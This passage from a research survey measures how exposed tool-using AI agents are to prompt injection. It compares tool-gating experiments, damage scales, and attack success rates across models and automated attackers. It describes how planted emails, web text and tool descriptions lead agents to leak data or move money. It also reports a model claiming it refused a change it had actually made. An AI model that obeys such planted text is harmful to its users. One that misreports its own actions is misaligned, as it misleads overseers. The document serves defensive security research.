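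Pairs of tools aren't always enough, either. The read_email tool can bring in both the attacker's text and the private mail, but if the private data is in a file store that outsiders can't write to, an attacker needs a third tool to get planted text to the model.

Labels take less work. An owner can mark whether each tool takes in outside text, reaches private data or sends data out, which takes 120 judgements for 40 tools, and flag any agent that can do all three. However, each kind of harm needs its own rule, since a fraudulent payment doesn't require private data. The rule would also flag many useful office agents without ranking them.

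Spera's closure can handle many such rules at once, and the calculation is fast. Writing the rules takes more work, and if nobody thinks of a dangerous combination, the calculation will classify it as safe.

Spera also considers minimal dangerous combinations, which become safe if the owner removes any one tool. According to the paper, deciding whether a given set is minimal in this sense is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast general method is known. This appears to be a mistake, because one can check by computing the closure of the whole set and then the closure with each tool left out in turn. A set of ten tools needs only 11 quick calculations.

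Listing *all* the minimal combinations can be very slow, though, because there may be so many. If an attack has 20 necessary steps and the agent has two interchangeable tools for each, there are 2²⁰ minimal combinations, or more than a million.

Jaskolka (2020), in *Evaluating the Exploitability of Implicit Interactions in Distributed Systems*, looks for unintended chains of influence between a system's components and scores each chain by the ways a compromised component could exploit it. One motive was that attack surface metrics often measure a whole system, which doesn't help engineers decide which weakness to fix.

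Jaskolka's method needs a formal specification of every component at three levels of detail, down to a concrete program. Nobody can write such a specification for a language model, so an analyst would have to assume that the model may pass anything to anything, and nearly every path would then be open. The method's scores also omit the damage an attack would do.

The surrounding software can close some of these paths. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends a policy on data flow between tools, so that a web-reading tool can't cause an email tool to send out private data. Enforcing such a policy would lower a score for the pair, but an owner who scores each tool separately would have to decide which tool's score to lower.

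### Distance from planted text to a privileged action

Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest measuring how far an attacker has to go. They draw a graph whose nodes are stages in the agent's operation and whose arrows show which stage can influence which. Some nodes are untrusted inputs (the set U) and some are privileged actions (the set Π). The privilege-escalation distance (PED) is the length of the shortest route from any of the inputs to any of the actions:

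PED = min dist(u, π), over all u in U and π in Π

Each arrow counts as 1 unless the analyst chooses otherwise, and a higher distance means more barriers.

For the office agent, let the privileged actions be sending mail, deleting files and moving money. A planted email reaches read_email, then the model, then send_email, so the distance is 3. The route to transfer_funds has an extra stage for the confirmation and a length of 4, but only the shortest route counts. The sum, the highest ratio and the distance compare as follows:

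| Agent | Sum | Highest ratio | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six tools | 15.33 | 5 | 3 |
| All except send_email | 10.33 | 3 | 4 |
| Mail reader | 9.00 | 5 | 3 |
| Draft writer | 9.00 | 5 | 3 |
| Command shell only | 5.00 | 5 | 3 |

The distance rightly stays the same when the company adds harmless tools, and improves when the company removes or guards the most exposed dangerous tool. But it doesn't distinguish the mail reader from the draft writer, because both can send an email in three steps.

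An analyst can fix this by making the privileged action "send private mail to a stranger" and adding a node for a model that has already read private mail. The mail reader's route then runs from a planted web page through search_web, the model, read_email, and the model with private mail to send_email, a distance of 5. The draft writer has no such route. The graph gives the right answer only after someone spots the dangerous combination and adds it.

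The number also depends on how finely the analyst divides the stages. Drawing the model as separate "planning" and "acting" stages adds 1 to the distance without making anything safer. A confirmation that employees always click through adds as much as one they read carefully. The definition treats the graph as fixed for each deployment, so the owner must redraw it whenever the agent gets a new tool.

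A better length for each arrow would be −log p, where p is the measured probability that an attack passes that step. Adding these lengths corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest route is the one most likely to succeed. If the model follows planted text 20% of the time and employees approve the resulting payment 50% of the time, the chance of a fraudulent payment is 10%, assuming each probability is measured given that the earlier steps succeeded. The distance would then measure the attacker's difficulty in units with a clear meaning, but it still wouldn't measure the size of the loss.

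### Comparing agents by what they contain

The most cautious method is to drop the numbers and call one agent more exposed than another only if it has all the other's tools and at least one more. This avoids arguments about grades, but it often can't rank two agents. Six tools can form 64 different sets, including the empty set, and in only about a third of the possible pairs does one set contain the other. With 20 tools, the share is about 0.6%. Real products don't have randomly selected tools, so these shares are only a rough guide.

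Manadhata and Wing's containment theorem still holds when one agent contains the other and everything else is the same. Combinations of tools don't undermine it, because any combination available in the smaller agent is also available in the larger one. Spera similarly proves that every subset of a safe set of capabilities is safe.

The theorem about weights also carries over in part. If the company restricts send_email to addresses inside the company, the agent can send only messages that it could already send, so no new attacks appear. A lower grade alone doesn't justify this conclusion, because the new version of the tool must also do only things the old version could do.

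For the same reason, an owner should compare tools by what they can do rather than by name. The six-tool agent and the command shell share no tool names. But if the shell holds the same credentials, its possible effects include all those of the six tools, so it correctly counts as the more exposed agent under containment, even though its total is 10.33 lower.

The theorems don't cover adding or removing a check that the software enforces, such as the one-time code for payments. If check_recipient is just a tool that the model may call, the agent could always have skipped it. Removing it then makes no new attack possible, though attacks that were already possible may succeed more often.

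## Controlled experiments on tool exposure and on damage done

An owner who removes a tool from an agent and changes nothing else can be sure that no new attack has become possible, but doesn't know how much safer the agent is. Experimenters can measure this by giving the same agent different sets of tools, planting the same attacks each time and counting how many succeed.

In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Suresh Babu ran such an experiment on RiskGate, a test they built. They recorded both a plain count of the risky tools the agent could see and a weighted sum, so their results also show what the weights added.

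### Hiding tools until the agent needs them

RiskGate has 100 tools for handling calendars, email and files. Iyer and Suresh Babu gave each tool a weight according to what it does:

- 0 for tools that only read, search or summarise
- 1 for tools that make reversible changes to the user's own things, such as moving a file
- 4 for tools that do something irreversible, reach outsiders or move money

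Two people labelled the tools independently. When they disagreed, for instance over whether create_draft should get a 0 or a 1, the tool got the higher weight. Twenty-six tools got a weight above zero. Those weights total 95, so 23 of the tools must have a weight of 4 and three a weight of 1.

Iyer and Suresh Babu wanted one irreversible action to count for more than two reversible ones. They describe 4 as the smallest whole-number weight that achieves this, but 3 is enough. They also say that the exact value matters little as long as the order holds and the gap is wide.

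Their method shows the model only the tool it needs for the next step. If the user asks the agent to reply to Dana's email about the budget, the surrounding software works out a chain of tools: search_emails, read_email, create_draft, send_email. It shows the model the first tool, runs that tool, then shows the next one, and so on.

The software also keeps any tool with a weight of 1 or 4 hidden until a trusted step has established a particular fact. For send_email the fact is a confirmed recipient, and for transfer_funds it is a confirmed payment. If no trusted step can establish the fact, the software asks the user for help and shows no risky tool.

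The weights matter when more than one chain leads to the goal. The software picks the chain with the lowest score:

score = number of tools + λ × sum of their weights

The owner chooses λ. At λ = 2, a tool with a weight of 4 adds 8 to the score, as much as eight extra steps, so the software will choose a much longer chain if that avoids the tool.

RiskGate has 182 tasks, of which 102 are ordinary. In the other 80, a dangerous tool looks useful before the agent has authority to use it. Iyer and Suresh Babu planted an attack in each of these 80 tasks in three different wordings, which gave 240 attack trials per method. They compared the gate with four other ways of choosing what the model sees:

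| Method | Tools the model sees | Risky tools in view | Weighted surface | Injection success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | The whole registry | 26.00 | 95.00 | 1.00 |
| Keyword filter | The ten that best match the request | 2.66 | 7.77 | 1.00 |
| State-aware filter | Those that could run at this point | 1.51 | 4.74 | 0.75 |
| Causal filter | The next in a chain to the goal | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
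| Gated, λ = 2 | The next in a chain, if authorised | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

The count and the weighted surface are averages per step. Injection success is the share of attack trials in which the agent called the tool the attacker wanted. All five methods completed every task.

Weighting ranked the methods in the same order as plain counting. This was almost inevitable because 23 of the 26 risky tools have the same weight, which makes the weighted surface of the full registry nearly four times the count. To test whether weights help, an experimenter would have to compare menus with different mixtures of tools, such as one with many reversible tools and another with a single irreversible one.

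The protection did not come from the size of the weights either. Iyer and Suresh Babu tried the gated method with λ from 0 to 4, and no attack succeeded at any setting. At λ = 0 the weights have no influence on which chain the software picks, but the gate still works because it depends only on whether a tool is risky at all.

The weights did affect whether the agent could finish its work. At λ = 0.5 the software kept choosing short chains through a dangerous tool, but the gate kept that tool hidden, so about 20 of the 182 tasks failed. The weighted surface was 0.23 at this setting and 0.34 at λ = 2, so an owner who chose by lowest score would have ended up with the agent that got stuck.

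The keyword filter reduced the weighted surface from 95 to 7.77, but every attack still succeeded because the one tool the attacker needed was among the ten still visible. Removing any risky tool lowers the total, but only removing send_email stops an attack that relies on it.

### What RiskGate leaves out

The agent in these trials was a simple program, not a language model, and it obeyed any planted instruction whenever the targeted tool was visible. This is a sensible worst case, but it makes "injection success" just the share of trials in which the filter left the target visible. With the full registry the target was always visible, so the result had to be 1.00.

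Iyer and Suresh Babu then replaced the program with seven language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon, and compared only the causal filter and the gate. Each model called the attacker's tool in exactly 25% of trials with the causal filter and in none with the gate. The gate used few extra tokens, averaging 2,456 per task against 2,101 for the causal filter.

Seven different models would not normally resist attacks equally well. They probably did here because the causal filter often shows only one tool, and the test software forced models to pick a tool where it could. A model that sees one tool and must pick can't refuse to call it. The check therefore confirms that a model can't call a tool it doesn't have, but it shows very little about how the models behave when they have a choice.

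Iyer and Suresh Babu wrote the tasks, the risk levels and the attacks themselves. They point out that the 25% figure is just the share of tasks, 20 out of 80, that they built around a dangerous shortcut. They say the most important gap in their evidence is that they did not test on attacks written by someone else.

The gate also depends on the authorising facts being true. In another 240 trials, the planted text could itself mark a recipient as confirmed or a deletion as approved, and injection success with the gate rose from 0.00 to 0.25, the same rate as without the gate.

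I think this is a serious problem for an office agent. In RiskGate, read_email can confirm the recipient, on the assumption that it uses verified details and not the text of the message. But read_email also brings in the attacker's text, so a small programming mistake there would open the gate. And once the agent can see send_email for a legitimate reply, the gate doesn't stop an attacker from changing the address or the contents.

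Two experiments with real models suggest that taking tools away still helps a good deal. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley used AgentDojo, a public test in which an agent works in a simulated office that contains planted attacks. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, took a harmful action on the attacker's behalf in 27 of 55 runs when it had all its tools, but only once when a filter removed dangerous tools.

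*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) covers agents that run commands on a computer. In one scenario, the agent chose a more powerful tool than it needed in 40% of runs. A stricter list of permitted tools reduced this to zero, but task success fell by 10%. In a scenario with planted instructions, the defence acted on the text rather than the tools, and unsafe behaviour fell only from 90% to about 50%. The drop in task success suggests that RiskGate's perfect completion rate is probably due in part to its tidy, artificial tasks.

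### The same success rate, very different damage

All of these experiments measure how often something goes wrong, so an attack that leaves a false draft in the mailbox counts the same as one that empties a bank account.

*What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* introduces DamageFlow, a test of the changes an agent makes in simulated mailboxes, document stores and code repositories. It gives each unauthorised change a Blast Radius Score based on the sensitivity of the resource, the impact of the action, how far the effect spreads and the cost of recovery. In a pilot with 80 scenarios, two agents each had an attack success rate of 20%, but one's score was 89 times the other's.

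Expected harm is probability times consequence, and these two agents have the same probability but very different consequences. This supports the basic idea of weighting by damage. The factor of 89 is less reliable, because someone who graded sensitivity or spread on a different scale could get a factor of 20 or 300 from the same events.

The accompanying defence, BlastGuard, works out from the user's request which tools and data the agent should need. It also tracks where outside text goes and does a dry run of risky calls before letting them take effect. It reduced the damage in the pilot while retaining 87.5% of the agent's usefulness on ordinary tasks.

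### A seven-level scale

Owiredu-Ashley's scale from L0 to L6 also grades what the agent did. L0 means no harm, L1 an attempt that a safeguard blocked, and L4 an effect that reaches another person or an outside address. The other levels cover the drafts, deletions, shared files and chains of actions described earlier. A program grades each action by checking whether it expanded someone's access, then whether it reached another party, then whether the agent could undo it. The run gets the grade of its worst action, or L6 if the harmful actions became more severe during the run.

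Owiredu-Ashley graded 410 runs by four models. Three of them (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) did nothing harmful in any run. Everything the study found out about severity therefore comes from GPT-4o mini. The main comparison was between no defence and "spotlighting", which puts markers around outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request:

| Worst action | No defence | Spotlighting |
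|---|---|---|
| L0 | 15 runs | 19 runs |
| L3 | 4 | 4 |
| L4 | 30 | 24 |
| L5 | 0 | 1 |
| L6 | 1 | 2 |
| Attack success rate | 48% | 40% |

Spotlighting lowered the success rate, but the number of runs at the top two levels rose from one to three. Owiredu-Ashley takes this to mean that the defence makes the remaining attacks worse. With 50 runs in each condition, a difference of two runs could easily be chance.

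Adding up these ordinal grades can make spotlighting look either helpful or harmful, depending on the number assigned to each level. If each run scores its level number, the total falls from 138 without a defence to 125 with spotlighting. If L5 instead counts as 20 and L6 as 40, the total rises from 172 to 208.

The success rate also leaves out many harmful actions. Without a defence, 35 of the 50 runs included a harmful action, but AgentDojo counted only 24 as successful attacks. The clearest example is the leak through a calendar invitation, which happened with the tool filter on. AgentDojo reported a success rate of zero for the filter because it checked only for an email to the attacker's address.

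To test whether other graders would assign the same grades, Owiredu-Ashley had three language models grade 188 of the runs from a plain description of each step. Their agreement was 0.91 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Depending on the model, their grades matched the program's in 86% to 97% of runs.

That agreement is much better than what Li and colleagues found for tool descriptions, because a grader who can see that the agent sent a file to a stranger has less to guess than one who knows only that a tool can share files. The sample was also fairly easy. With 94 runs at L0 and 79 at L4, the judges mostly had to tell harmless runs from runs in which something reached an outsider. Only three runs were at L6, and all three judges graded each of them L4. Their grades accounted for the message to the attacker but not for the added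 harm of deleting the record of it.

### How far an attack gets into a data system

A data agent answers questions by querying databases and running analysis code. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, wrote 350 attacks and tried them on four open-source data agents and two commercial ones. For attacks that aimed to make the agent do something unauthorised, they graded damage on the open-source agents by how far the effect reached. Two of these agents, with 150 attacks on each, make an instructive pair:

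| Furthest effect of the attack | DataInterpreter | DB-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 59.3% |
| A single response | 6.7% | 10.7% |
| The rest of the session | 8.0% | 18.7% |
| The agent's own container | 0.0% | 11.3% |
| The host machine, the network or other files | 9.3% | 0.0% |

Only 24% of attacks on DataInterpreter had any effect, compared with about 41% on DB-GPT. But 14 attacks on DataInterpreter reached the machine it ran on or beyond, and none did on DB-GPT. An attacker who gets that far can schedule a job that keeps running commands long after the session ends.

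DB-GPT runs its code in a container, a sealed-off environment that the code can't easily leave. DataInterpreter had no such protection, and Wang and colleagues attribute the low success rate of attacks on it to its frequent failure to connect to the database, which kept the attacks from getting through. An owner who graded each agent's code-running tool by its name and description would give both the same damage grade and miss the most important difference, which is that only DB-GPT's tool runs in a container.

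How easy a tool was to misuse also depended on the language model behind it. Wang and colleagues changed only the language model in DB-GPT. With DeepSeek-V3.2, planted database queries worked in 24% of attempts and planted program code in 68%. With GPT-5.2, the queries worked in 48% and the code in 16%. Each figure comes from only 25 attempts, but the reversal is large. A tool's effort grade may therefore need revising whenever the owner changes models.

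Wang and colleagues used separate measures for different kinds of damage. For attacks meant to produce a wrong answer, they measured how close the answer came to the attacker's chosen figure. For attacks meant to waste resources, they calculated the ratio of the malicious request's resource use to that of a normal request.

Results differed considerably across the three kinds of damage. The commercial agent from Databricks blocked almost every attempt at unauthorised action, but two techniques for planting misleading evidence each worked on it 80% of the time. Requests designed to trigger resource-intensive queries succeeded about a third of the time on LAMBDA, one of the open-source agents, and those that succeeded took on average 46 times as long as normal. In one case LAMBDA tried to combine two tables of 13.8 million rows each and stopped responding for half an hour. RiskGate would give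 a tool that can only read data a weight of 0, even though such a tool could make an agent unresponsive without changing anything in the database.

### Do scores set in advance predict damage?

To justify weighting tools by damage potential, a study would have to grade the tools first, let attackers misuse them, measure the harm independently and check whether the higher-graded tools caused more harm. None of these studies does this. Iyer and Suresh Babu set weights in advance but recorded only whether the agent made a call. DamageFlow and the data-agent study grade damage after it occurs. Owiredu-Ashley's program starts from a table of what each of 24 tools can do, but it takes the final grade from the same table, so the results can't show that the table is wrong.

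The experiment would not be expensive. Owiredu-Ashley's 410 runs cost less than $15 in model fees. The harder part is finding a measure of harm, such as hours of repair work, records lost or money paid out, that doesn't depend on the original grades.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) comes nearest. Its agents worked on the customer-service and IT desks of a simulated company, using tools that a registry tagged as low, medium or high severity. After each of 2,128 runs, a program compared the database with its starting state and listed every change the task had not authorised. Nobody attacked the agents, which did the damage while carrying out requests that contained traps.

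In one task, Llama 3.3 70B said it had refused a forbidden change in 12 of the 16 runs in which it had made an unauthorised one. A grader who read only the agent's words and did not check the database would have marked those 12 runs as safe.

Khurdi held out three models until the tests were final, and these models produced 42 damaging runs. Only nine of those runs involved a tool tagged as irreversible. In the other 33, the agent did the damage with tools whose effects were in principle reversible. At first sight, this counts against severity tags, because owners would have worried less about the tools that did most of the damage.

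The details make the result less striking. Twenty of the 42 runs came from a single task, in which the agent was supposed to leave a change request alone because the approval board had not authorised it. Khurdi treats going ahead as irreversible because resetting the record can't supply the missing approval. But in 18 of the 20 runs the agent only edited text, such as a description or closing note, which seems much less serious than moving the request forward. The proportions also depend on which traps Khurdi chose to build.

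A tool's tag doesn't reflect how many changes the agent makes with it. In one run, the agent reassigned 189 customer cases that it should not have touched, yet the run's severity was low, because a run takes the highest tag among its changes and the reassignment tool has a low tag. Khurdi acknowledges this and declined to add a term for volume after seeing the results, since there was no principled way to decide how many small changes equal one large one.

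Because the severity of a run comes from the tags, Khurdi's data can't show whether the tags were right. Five of the 20 tasks involved prices, so the program could have measured their damage in dollars, independently of the tags, but none of the 42 damaging runs came from those tasks.

### Labels for what an owner can undo

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, graded 536 tools from 20 MCP servers by a single ingredient of damage, whether anyone can reverse the effect. Their five classes run from no effect, through restorable, compensable and hard to recover, to irreversible. They then took 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on public tests, assigned classes to the tools in the recordings, and worked out when different rules would have paused the agent to ask the user:

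| When the agent must ask | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Requests for approval in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before using a high-severity tool | 9 | 1,087 |
| Before making any change | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session rule | 29 | 1,904 |

Once the agent has read data, the session rule treats any tool that could send that data to an unapproved outside address as irreversible. All 11 extra attack actions the rule paused involved fetching a web page, which looks like reading but can also send information out.

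An owner who required confirmation only for the most severe tools would have missed 20 of the 29 attack actions. This is the best evidence so far that a severity ranking alone is a poor guide to where confirmations should go, and it fits the argument that tools become dangerous in combination. But the evidence is still thin. Waghmare and Sufi could link only 29 of the 47 successful attacks in the recordings to a particular action. If fetching a web page counts as ordinary reading, the session rule does no better than asking before every change. A replay also can't show what the user would have answered or how much harm a pause would have prevented.

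Waghmare and Sufi also tested some of the labels by trying to undo the tools' actions. The registry labelled git_commit, which saves a version of a programming project, as restorable. The documented undo worked in ordinary cases but lost the record of a merge if one was in progress. After a browser tab was closed, unsaved text in a plain text box could be recovered in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. When a colleague had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the saved copy always erased the colleague's work.

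These tests were small and used hand-picked tools, but they checked a label against what actually happened. They also suggest that reversibility depends on the setting as well as the tool. Even people who know the scale well apply it differently. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with an AI assistant, only 75 matched the registry, and 67 of the other 73 were higher.

### Predicting the damage of a single action

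Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, predicted damage shortly before each action and measured it shortly afterwards. Their agent repairs faults in a test version of a social network, which runs as 30 small linked programs. Before each repair, a simulation estimates which services the repair would disrupt:

predicted damage = Σ (traffic of each service × probability that the repair degrades it)

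This has the same form as the expected-harm formula behind Manadhata and Wing's sums, but the probabilities come from a simulation instead of all being assumed to equal 1. The agent combines the prediction with a grade for how easily it can reverse that type of repair, and asks a person when the combined risk is too high.

Without the simulation, the agent degraded 14.2% of the services that had been working before the repair. With it, the agent degraded 5.2% and fixed more of the faults (87.4% against 78%). The agent sent 35% of its proposed repairs to a person, which would lower the damage even if the predictions were useless. If it had chosen those repairs at random and people had stopped every harmful one, the damage would have fallen only to about 9%. So the predictions probably helped the agent identify some of the more harmful repairs, although the simulation also improved its ability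 to roll repairs back, and Cai and colleagues report no direct comparison of predicted and actual damage.

The reversibility grades strongly affect the result. Restoring an earlier configuration has a grade of 0.90 out of 1, so the agent may do it without asking, however much disruption the simulation predicts. Restarting a service has a grade of 0.10, so the agent must ask unless the predicted damage is less than about 44% of that of the worst available option. Cai and colleagues set these grades from 30 past recoveries, which is more evidence than most tool weights are based on.

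They score one repair to one service at one moment, though. The predicted damage is higher for restarting a service that many others depend on than for restarting an idle one, even though the agent uses the same tool for both. Their results favour estimating damage just before the agent acts, when the target and circumstances are known, over giving the restart tool a fixed weight in advance.

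## Attack experiments: how much effort it takes to misuse a tool

In Manadhata and Wing's metric, effort is the access rights a method requires, which stay the same until somebody changes the software. An AI agent calls its tools itself, so an attacker needs no such rights, but does have to manage three other things:

- delivery, getting text to a place where the agent reads it
- obedience, getting the model to do what the text asks
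- clearance, getting the model's tool call past any confirmations or limits

If each has a probability, given that the earlier steps succeeded, the chance that one planted message does harm is their product:

P(harm) = P(delivery) × P(obedience) × P(clearance)

Multiplying this probability by the tool's damage gives the tool's expected harm. Manadhata and Wing set all their probabilities to 1. For agents, experimenters have published many estimates of the probability of obedience since 2025, but far fewer of the other two probabilities.

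### Delivery depends on what the agent reads

Delivering an attack often takes almost no effort. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which attackers planted text where an outsider could plausibly write, such as product reviews, code comments and advertisements beside a web page. An attacker can also publish a tool. In *Attractive Metadata Attack*, Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025) got older models to choose a malicious tool 81% to 95% of the time just by changing the description in its listing.

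The effort per victim can be even lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a target. If an agent reads each email and has a 1% chance of obeying it, the attacker can expect to control about ten agents.

This part of the effort depends on the tools the agent uses to read. If the owner of the office agent limited read_email to messages from colleagues, a stranger's email could no longer trigger send_email, delete_file or transfer_funds. All three would become harder to misuse without being changed themselves.

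### Obedience depends mostly on the model

*IterInject* (2026) tried the same 248 attacks on four language models, revising each attack after a failure:

| Model | Successful attacks | Share | Average tries up to the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 86 | 35% | 6.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 150 | 60% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 162 | 65% | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 237 | 96% | 1.6 |

The averages leave out attacks that never succeeded, so they understate the effort needed, most of all for GLM-5.1. By this measure, replacing GLM-5.1 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash would make the agent's tools nearly three times as easy to misuse, even if the tools themselves stayed the same.

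The owner can't assume that a more capable model will be safer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between scores on a hard science test and resistance to attack across the 13 models in their contest, and that link could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attackers succeeded on 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

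A newer model isn't necessarily safer either. VentureBeat reported that every attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a coding test in February 2026, but that 7.03% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 three months later. The attackers may have improved between the two tests, so the increase may not be entirely due to the model.

It can even be unclear which model the owner is relying on. When a filter detects certain cybersecurity content in a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests it handled and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The test's rate for "Fable 5.1" is therefore almost entirely a rate for Opus 4.8. The two models' results aren't directly comparable, because the filter decides which requests each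 one answers.

All this matters less for ranking tools within one agent than for comparing agents. Suppose the office agent's model obeys 2% of planted instructions, whatever they ask for, and employees approve half of the fraudulent payments it proposes. With the earlier damage grades and certain delivery, the expected harms are:

- send_email: 5 × 0.02 = 0.10
- read_email: 3 × 0.02 = 0.06
- transfer_funds: 5 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.05

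With a model that obeys 20% of planted instructions, the figures become 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5. Every weight rises tenfold, so the order stays the same. But if a buyer compares this agent with another by their totals, the choice of model could affect the comparison more than any difference between their tools.

### What happens after many attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1%. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. An owner who considers a 1% success rate safe is therefore assuming that attackers won't try very often.

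Several published results give success rates for both one attempt and many. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, and the rest from Anthropic's system card of September 2026. The last column is a calculation of what independent attempts would give:

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent |
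|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% after 15 | 8.6% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.5% |

Models have clearly become better at resisting attacks, but the tests differ, so the table doesn't show how much they improved from one row to the next. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest with about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. On a selected set of attacks from that contest, the attack success rate came close to 100% within ten queries for most models. In the September 2026 results, the rate after 15 attempts was 9.2% for the strongest model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most others.

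Every measured figure for repeated attempts is lower than it would be if the attempts were independent. Rounding could explain the gap for Fable 5.1, but not the one for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts.

The most likely reason is that the average combines situations with very different success rates. Suppose the 1% is an average over two equally common kinds of task, one where attacks succeed 2% of the time and one where they never do. After 100 attempts on each task, the attacker has succeeded in about 43% of tasks instead of 63%, and further attempts cannot raise this above 50%.

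In Anthropic's coding tests, Shade, an automated attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan, made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning on, 2.68% of its attempts succeeded. In 13 of the scenarios, all 200 attempts failed. If the risk had been the same in every scenario, the chance of that happening in any one of them would have been about 0.4%, and Shade would probably have succeeded at least once in all 40.

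Attacks that work once also tend to work again. New attempts on the Claude and GPT models rarely succeeded, but when Dziemian and colleagues reran the attacks that had worked on these models, they succeeded again at least half the time. An attacker who has found one working message can therefore reuse it with a much better chance of success than the 1% for a new attempt.

Attackers can also learn from failures, which raises their chances later, but somebody is more likely to notice repeated attempts. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the number of successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

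An owner should also check what counts as a success, because an attack that the user notices afterwards may still have emptied the account. In that contest, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply met certain conditions, usually that it gave the user no hint of what had happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, nearly twice its official attack success rate of 8.5%.

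### The same model against a better attacker

Gray Swan later trained a stronger version of Shade, for longer and on more varied attacks, and Anthropic published results for both versions on the same 40 coding scenarios. All the models had extended reasoning on and no special protection against prompt injection:

| Model | Older attacker: attempts that succeeded | Older attacker: scenarios broken | Stronger attacker: attempts that succeeded | Stronger attacker: scenarios broken |
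|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 | 19.47% | 36 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 | 90.93% | 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 | 56.87% | 38 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 | 86.87% | 40 |

The rate for Opus 5 rose 34-fold with no change to the model or its tools. Opus 5 was much harder to attack than Fable 5.1 with the older attacker but much easier with the stronger one, so an owner who had chosen between them based on the older figures would have had to reconsider.

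These rates are far higher than most real attackers could achieve. Gray Swan trained both versions on the same scenarios it used in the test, and a real attacker usually can't practise on the target's own tasks or try 200 times unnoticed. Anthropic calls the stronger test "highly permissive" for this reason. But a low rate may reflect the attacker's limits as much as the model's resistance.

Smaller changes to the test can also affect the results. In July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Opus 5 had a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's general test. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added. The September test also let an older model answer some requests, which may account for part of the difference.

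Skilled attackers also reduce the effort for later attackers. Dziemian and colleagues' test set included 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the contest. These attacks worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, never worked on Opus 4.5. Allodi's data on ordinary software show a similar pattern, where a reliable exploit takes work to build but very little to reuse.

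### Clearance: filters, limits and people

Clearance is the part of an attacker's effort that an owner can set for each tool, and a limit in the surrounding software stays in place when the model changes.

Some safeguards act earlier, on incoming text. Anthropic's "probes" inspect what a tool returns and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. Against the stronger attacker, they cut the success rate on Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%. The attacker still broke all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts, so the probes only slowed an attacker who was willing to keep trying.

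Adding a check on outgoing tool calls gave better results in a test of browser agents. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attack attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, with successes in 10 of 110 scenarios. With both the probes and the check, none succeeded. But testers had developed the fixed set of attacks against an older model, so the attacks weren't designed to get around this defence.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that goes further, deciding whether to allow each call just before it runs. The software uses the user's own request to determine what the agent may do, then compares that with the call's actual effects. Text the model has read or written can't widen the permission, which addresses RiskGate's weakness to forged approvals.

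They give a good reason for waiting to inspect a tool's use until the agent is about to act. An add-on for sending email, for example, may include a description that tells the model how to write the message. An honest description provides a template, while a malicious one tells the model to copy in a password. The code is identical in both cases, so an owner who inspects only the code before installing the add-on can't tell them apart. Just before the agent sends the message, a check can find the password in it.

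An attacker that adapted to PACE failed on all 30 targets. This is encouraging, but zero successes in 30 trials is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of almost 10%. The experiments also used a more permissive configuration than the one the paper's strongest proof covers.

None of these experiments tested whether a tired employee would approve a payment request. The office agent's effort grade of 3 for tools that need confirmation was a guess, and research on obedience can't improve it. An owner could easily test it by having the agent propose a few false payments and counting how many employees approve them.

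### Do models resist the more harmful calls?

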